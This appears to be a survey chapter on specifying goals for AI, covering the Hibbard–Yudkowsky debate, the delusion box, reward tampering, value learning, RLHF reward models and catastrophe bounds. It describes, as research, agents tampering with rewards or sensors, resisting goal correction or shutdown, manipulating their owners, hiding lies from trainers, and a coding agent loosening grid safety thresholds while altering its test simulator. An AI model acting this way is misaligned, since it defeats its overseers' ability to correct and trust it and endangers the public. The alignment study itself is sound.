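Hibbard knew that a machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die. If one person's happiness is 0.9 and another's is 0.1, the average is 0.5, but it rises to 0.9 if the second person dies. By 2006 he wanted the machine to count the dead as maximally unhappy. With 0 as the lowest score, the death would then lower the average to 0.45.

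Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the recogniser without making anyone happy. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes an early version in which the AI replaces people with tiny mannequins. (SIAI was the earlier name of Yudkowsky's institute.) In a draft book chapter three years later, the AI might instead spread molecular pictures of smiley faces across the galaxy. The scheme would appear to work until the AI was powerful enough to do this.

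Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. A baby first values warmth and milk, then comes to love its mother in a much richer way. Hibbard valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never wanted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that reinforcement learning merely separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, as Yudkowsky's own discussions of goals do. He also thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because the AI would have to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

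In an email discussion headed *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the designer wants. Suppose the training examples label three human smiles "plus" and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars "minus". A rule that accepts only human smiles fits these labels, but so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces, so even a very intelligent AI could not determine from the examples alone which rule the designer meant. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the AI would not return its code to be fixed when the two rules gave different answers, because that code determines what it does.

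Hibbard had by then given up hard-wiring and preferred a 2004 design in which the machine keeps learning to recognise happiness and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements. Yudkowsky thought this machine might fill the world with tiny speakers that play sounds of approval. Hibbard replied that a machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn the human consensus, and that people agree almost unanimously about what is human.

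Later AI systems support part of each position. A language model can explain that a smiley face is not a happy person, so Hibbard was right that a capable AI would know the difference. But two goals fitted the CoinRun agent's training equally well, and it learned the wrong one. Hacker-Opus attacked a target after describing it as real, so an AI can also know what people would object to and still do it.

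Hibbard's remark about motives and means is correct as a definition, but it does not answer an objection about motives. It does show that the objection applies beyond reinforcement learning, since an AI could just as easily learn the wrong utility function from examples. Yudkowsky had no working alternative, and by 2006 he could think of hardly any positive proposals in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still believed.

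### The delusion box

Even a perfect recogniser would be useless if the AI could change the recogniser's input. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents this possibility with a "delusion box", an imaginary device between the agent and the rest of its environment. The agent can program the box to replace any observation, including its reward, with another.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward is the reading of a sensor that measures how much of the floor is clean. People keep making a mess, so the robot gets an average reward of 0.6 per step by cleaning. If it alters the reading instead, it gets 1.0 per step, so a robot that maximises reward will alter the reading and stop cleaning.

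The robot might not be sure that the box exists. Let P be its confidence that it does. If it tries to use the box, it expects a reward of at least P × 1. If it works honestly, it expects at most 0.6P + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the full 1 when there is no box. Using the box is better when P exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 71%. If honest work earns 0.6 either way and a failed attempt earns nothing, the threshold drops to 60%.

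Giving the agent a goal in place of a reward does not solve the problem if the goal refers only to what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that scores 1 for achieving its goal, halved for every step it takes. If honest success takes ten steps and faking the evidence with the box takes one, then under their formula the agent uses the box once its confidence that this will work exceeds 2⁻⁹, or about 0.2%. An agent rewarded for correct predictions also uses the box, because it can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

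Of the four agents compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, since faking its observations would teach it nothing about the world. But it would clean the floor only if it expected to learn something from it.

An agent with a delusion box may still be harmful. In an extension of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. The reward maximiser then behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code, because it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it survives. It might therefore treat anyone who tried to switch it off as a threat. Ring and Orseau's argument is informal and relies on simplifying conditions, but it seems sound for an agent that maximises future reward.

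### Scoring the world

In 2012 Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions as a remedy. The agent infers a model of the world from its observations, then applies its utility function to the state of the world in that model. Hibbard gave the example of his dogs, who were out of sight and silent while he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy, so he had no wish to deceive himself about them. An agent with a utility function of this kind would avoid a device that kept it from knowing how the dogs were.

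The cleaning robot's goal could likewise be a clean floor rather than a particular sensor reading. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues made a related proposal in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Their agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores it with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Yudkowsky's AI judged a broken goal system in the same way.

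These two remedies protect against different kinds of tampering. The table gives the average score per step that each robot expects, assuming that if it tampers, it stops cleaning and the floor becomes completely dirty.

| What the robot scores | Clean honestly | Rewrite the reward function | Alter the sensor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward it will receive | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predicted sensor readings, using the current function | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
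| The predicted state of the floor, using the current function | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Only the robot in the last row has no reason to tamper with either the function or the sensor. But it may resist its owner's attempts to correct its goal. If the owner wants to replace "clean floors" with "quiet evenings", the robot can predict that it will clean less after the change, which is a loss by its current standard. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the robot plan as though its goal will never change. It then has no reason to protect the goal, but it also doesn't prepare for the new one.

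Hibbard's design needs an accurate model of the world. He defends this requirement in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* by arguing that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He is right, but the designer must also write a function that picks out the floor, or the dogs' happiness, in a model that the agent has yet to learn. "Clean" is also hard to define. If the function rewarded a robot for having little left to dust, the robot could satisfy it by throwing away everything in the house.

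### Leaving the utility function uncertain

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes an agent that doesn't need a single utility function chosen in advance. The agent is given a set of possible utility functions and a probability for each, and it updates these probabilities as it acts and observes. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the set.

Suppose a robot finds papers on the floor. It estimates an 80% chance that its owner wants them tidied, in which case tidying has a value of 5, and a 20% chance that she is sorting them, in which case tidying has a value of −30. Tidying has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so leaving the papers alone, which has a value of 0, is better. If asking first reduces the value by 1, it has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3, so asking is best.

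*Value learners and wireheading* explains that this agent updates its probabilities using its whole history of interaction, including its own actions. So if the robot has used the delusion box to make the owner appear to approve, a sensible update rule will ignore the apparent approval.

Critics, including Hibbard, pointed out that a reinforcement learner could behave like Dewey's agent if its designer programmed the reward function to match. Dewey's proposal still helps if uncertainty makes the agent ask before it acts. But someone has to write both the set of utility functions and the rule for what counts as evidence, and a mistake in the rule can make the agent confidently pursue the wrong goal.

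An agent that learns its values may try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when this is a problem for certain kinds of agent. Suppose a robot will adopt whichever goal its owner names. It expects to score 10 if she says "tidy the house" and 4 if she says "mend the roof". If a neutral question makes the answers equally likely, the robot's expected score is 7. If a leading question guarantees the first answer, its expected score is 10, so it will ask the leading question.

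Armstrong describes an "indifferent" agent that has nothing to gain from influencing its owner's answer. Another solution is for the agent to treat the owner's words as evidence about what she already wants, so that it learns little from an answer it has manipulated. De Font-Reaulx's agent ignores a drug-induced pleasant taste for the same reason. But to treat words as evidence, the agent needs its designer to specify how people's words relate to what they want, which may be as hard as writing the utility function.

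### Learning the reward from comparisons

In practice, developers usually ask people which of two outputs is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used about 900 such comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to describe in code. For language models, people usually compare two answers to the same prompt.

The developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the network gives to A and B, the usual formula is

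P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If people choose A in 88% of comparisons, the best fit has R(A) − R(B) = 2. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. The network can then score answers that nobody has compared, and developers use those scores as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Like Hibbard's recogniser, a reward model may give high scores to things its trainers would have rejected. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. If λ is the weight on reward relative to this penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(λ × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers were equally likely and the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher, the trained model gives that answer 62% of the time with λ = 0.25, 88% of the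 time with λ = 1, and almost always with λ = 5. A small λ limits both the damage from a mistake in the reward model and how much the system can improve.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that practitioners mostly try to improve measured performance at particular skills, not to match a specific set of values. The reward model is a training tool, and few developers would claim it fully describes what they want.

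### When a means looks like an end

Comparisons also leave it unclear why someone prefers what they choose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. In reinforcement learning terms, her choice may reflect the value of vegetables rather than their immediate reward.

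Marklund and colleagues show how badly this confusion can turn out in a world with three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a halfway state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, M. From the goal, the agent always returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability, ε. It can stay in the halfway state indefinitely.

If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one halfway and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 100 = 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the halfway state is wrong by 2 points, +1 instead of −1, while the goal's reward is still 100. An agent that stays halfway gets a learned reward of 1 per step, while one that keeps moving gets 101/102 = 0.99. The best policy under the learned reward is therefore to stay, although the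 true reward for staying is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

The usual way of fitting a reward model can produce a much larger error. If people compare single steps and account for future benefits, the fitted reward equals the true value of each state plus a constant. Relative to the common state, the halfway state has a value of about 97 and the goal about 99, so the learned reward for being halfway is almost as high as for reaching the goal. With longer comparisons, the fitted reward mixes reward and value, but the paper proves that any fixed proportion of value causes the failure if M is large enough and ε small enough.

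Potential-based shaping also uses estimates of value, but unlike the reward model, it subtracts the value of the agent's previous state. With no discounting, an agent therefore gains nothing by staying where it is.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

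Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The reward model might learn to reward the therapist for getting a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, an early step in treatment. Curing the patient would end this reward, so the therapist might repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and real reward models probably do not mix reward and value in exactly the way the paper assumes. The paper does identify the worrying case, in which the agent can rarely return to the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. A provider would probably notice the therapist's behaviour and correct the reward, but another intermediate step might then cause the same trouble.

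### How much information a safe objective needs

Correcting mistakes one at a time works only if none of them is disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), asks how much a designer would have to specify in advance to rule out disaster. It calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and not the actions that led to them. The main theorem makes strong assumptions:

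- The agent knows its environment and always finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the environment.
- The designer's true preferences about different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other.
- These preferences are also independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

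Let p be the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. Let V be the lowest acceptable performance, and let b measure how well an agent does by maximising an arbitrary objective unrelated to the designer's. (Strictly, b is the average true reward from the best such objective, plus half its standard deviation.) If the agent is to do at least as well as V, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

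(1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be achievable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs to list about a million safe ones to expect one of them to be achievable.

With V = 0.5, b = 0.001 and p = 1/1,000,000, the bracket is about 4 bits and the total is about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the length of a novel, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be astronomically larger. They suggest that describing one complete outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured, and a long description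 is not enough to show that they are rare.

The independence of preferences is probably the least realistic assumption. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will almost certainly dislike one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays large if the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. That condition seems doubtful for large groups, since an agent might easily prevent blackouts in general even if it could not produce any exact sequence of events.

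Still, the paper explains well why a bad objective is more dangerous in a more capable agent. Its example is a coding agent that manages the software for an electricity grid and whose objective is to reduce outages and pass simulated tests. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get any of its code accepted. A very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid would then be at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

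Limiting the agent's ability can therefore help. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, a designer who picks a suitable objective and a small enough λ can do better than having no useful AI, even if the objective contains very little information. The designer could also keep updating the objective as the agent acts, which removes one of the theorem's assumptions. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze a system's weights. Such a system does not explicitly maximise its objective, so the theorem does not directly show that it is dangerous.

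### Designing rewards and doing without them

Byrnes concludes from problems like these that reward functions need a research field of their own. He argues that researchers have worked hard on learning algorithms but have done little work on how the choice of reward shapes what an agent comes to want. Many proposed rewards depend only on what an agent visibly does or brings about. Suppose a lie earns 1 point and a trainer who catches it deducts 20. If the trainer catches 10% of lies, each has an expected reward of 1 − 2 = −1. If an agent learns to hide its lies so well that the trainer catches only 1%, each has an expected reward of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the same reward can train an agent to hide lies as readily as to be honest.

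Byrnes thinks human social instincts work differently, because they also respond to what a person is thinking. Someone can feel bad at the thought of disappointing a friend who will never find out. He hopes researchers can work out how the brain does this and build something similar. The programme is reasonable, but it needs a reliable way to recognise such thoughts in a learned network. Rewarding a system for having certain thoughts could also teach it to imitate whatever the detector responds to.

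Other designs have no explicit utility function. A developer can train a system on demonstrations, adjusting it to make the actions people took more probable. This scores actions directly, so it does not encourage the system to search for unexpected ways to produce an outcome. But the system copies people's mistakes, and its small errors can take it into situations that nobody demonstrated. If it has a 99% chance of acting correctly at each step, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. It is also unlikely to find a cure that no person knows how to find, so developers want to reward outcomes as well.

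A system trained on demonstrations can still act as if it had goals. For example, a network that has learned to copy a strong chess player will choose moves that tend to win.

Developers can also specify an AI's goal through written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and developers train it on the improved answers. A model then uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. Ordinary language can cover far more than a formula, but the method depends on the model interpreting the principles as the writers intended. Hibbard's complaint that laws are ambiguous applies here too, although a language model captures much more about what people usually mean than a system of fixed rules does.

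Current developers combine these methods. They first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then usually train it on demonstrations of good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, and may use automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, together with reward models that reflect human ratings or written principles. Marklund and colleagues describe objectives for coding agents that mix all of these. Developers also keep the model close to its earlier version or stop training early. The finished system therefore usually contains no single function that anyone could read to find out its goal.

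| Design | Who supplies the goal | Where the signal is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed happiness recogniser (Hibbard, 2001) | Designers, through labelled examples | In a recogniser inside the machine | Accepts things nobody labelled, such as smiley faces |
| Hand-written reward | An engineer | In a reward that reaches the agent from outside | The agent finds a loophole or alters the signal |
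| Model-based utility (Hibbard, 2012) | A designer | In a function applied to the agent's model of the world | The model is wrong, or the function picks out the wrong thing in it |
| Current reward function (Everitt and colleagues) | A designer | In a function applied to predicted futures | The agent fakes its observations or resists correction |
| Uncertain utility (Dewey) | A designer, through a set of functions and an update rule | In the agent's probabilities for those functions | The rule is wrong, or the agent influences the evidence |
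| Learned reward model | People who compare results | In a second network used during training | Rewards a means as if it were an end |
| Demonstrations | People who show what to do | In the match between the system's actions and theirs | Copies mistakes and goes wrong in unfamiliar situations |
| Written principles | Whoever writes them | In a model's judgements during training | The model misreads the principles or applies them inconsistently |
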